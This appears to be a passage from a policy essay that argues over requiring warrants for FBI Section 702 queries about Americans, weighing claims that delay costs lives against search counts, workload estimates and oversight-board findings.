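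Investigators can also get a warrant without a suspect when they know where and when a crime took place, as the police did in *Chatrie*. The objection to requiring a warrant is strongest when no crime has happened and officials want to search a population for people who might commit one. A warrant requirement would block that search. Davidson considers this the purpose of the rule, telling NPR that agencies were collecting data "you would never get a warrant for", as Resch recounts. Blocking such searches is a loss only if they work, and the rarity of real targets suggests that they would mostly flag innocent people.

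### Objection: delay costs lives

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA warned Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 would endanger people at home and troops abroad. Their letter concerned the whole programme, but officials make much the same case against query warrants. They argue that plots can move quickly, that an application takes lawyers' time, and that an agent who expects a long form may not bother to run the search. The Foundation for American Innovation supports warrants but shares the last concern, fearing that adding them to agencies' existing layers of approval would make officials too cautious to do their jobs.

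The workload looks manageable. If each of the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 had needed a warrant application, and each application had taken a hypothetical ten hours, about 37 people could have prepared them. At the 2022 level of 119,383 searches, it would have taken about 600 people. Many searches find nothing to read, so the true numbers would be lower. But an AI model working for an agent can run thousands of searches a day. At that scale, having to get a warrant for each person would become a real constraint, which is partly what supporters of the requirement want.

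The emergency exception lets agents read first and report within 14 days if they reasonably believe that death or serious injury is imminent. It would not help an agent with a vague tip about an attack some months away. That agent would have to build a case by other means, which could one day take too long to prevent an attack.

The available evidence suggests that the risk of a warrant rule leading to deaths is small, though the public record is incomplete. In 2023 the oversight board found that agencies had not shown that searches for Americans' information had "nearly as significant value" as Section 702 overall, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The FBI cut those searches by 95% between 2022 and 2024. Officials who believe a warrant rule would lead to deaths could make a much stronger case by describing what the bureau missed in those two years.

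The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress require warrants and, in return, remove internal approvals that slow legitimate surveillance and give the programme a stable future. An agent who has a judge's permission arguably has less need for approval from several supervisors. But the trade would be a poor one if it also eliminated the search logs, because a judge sees only the searches that agents ask permission to make.
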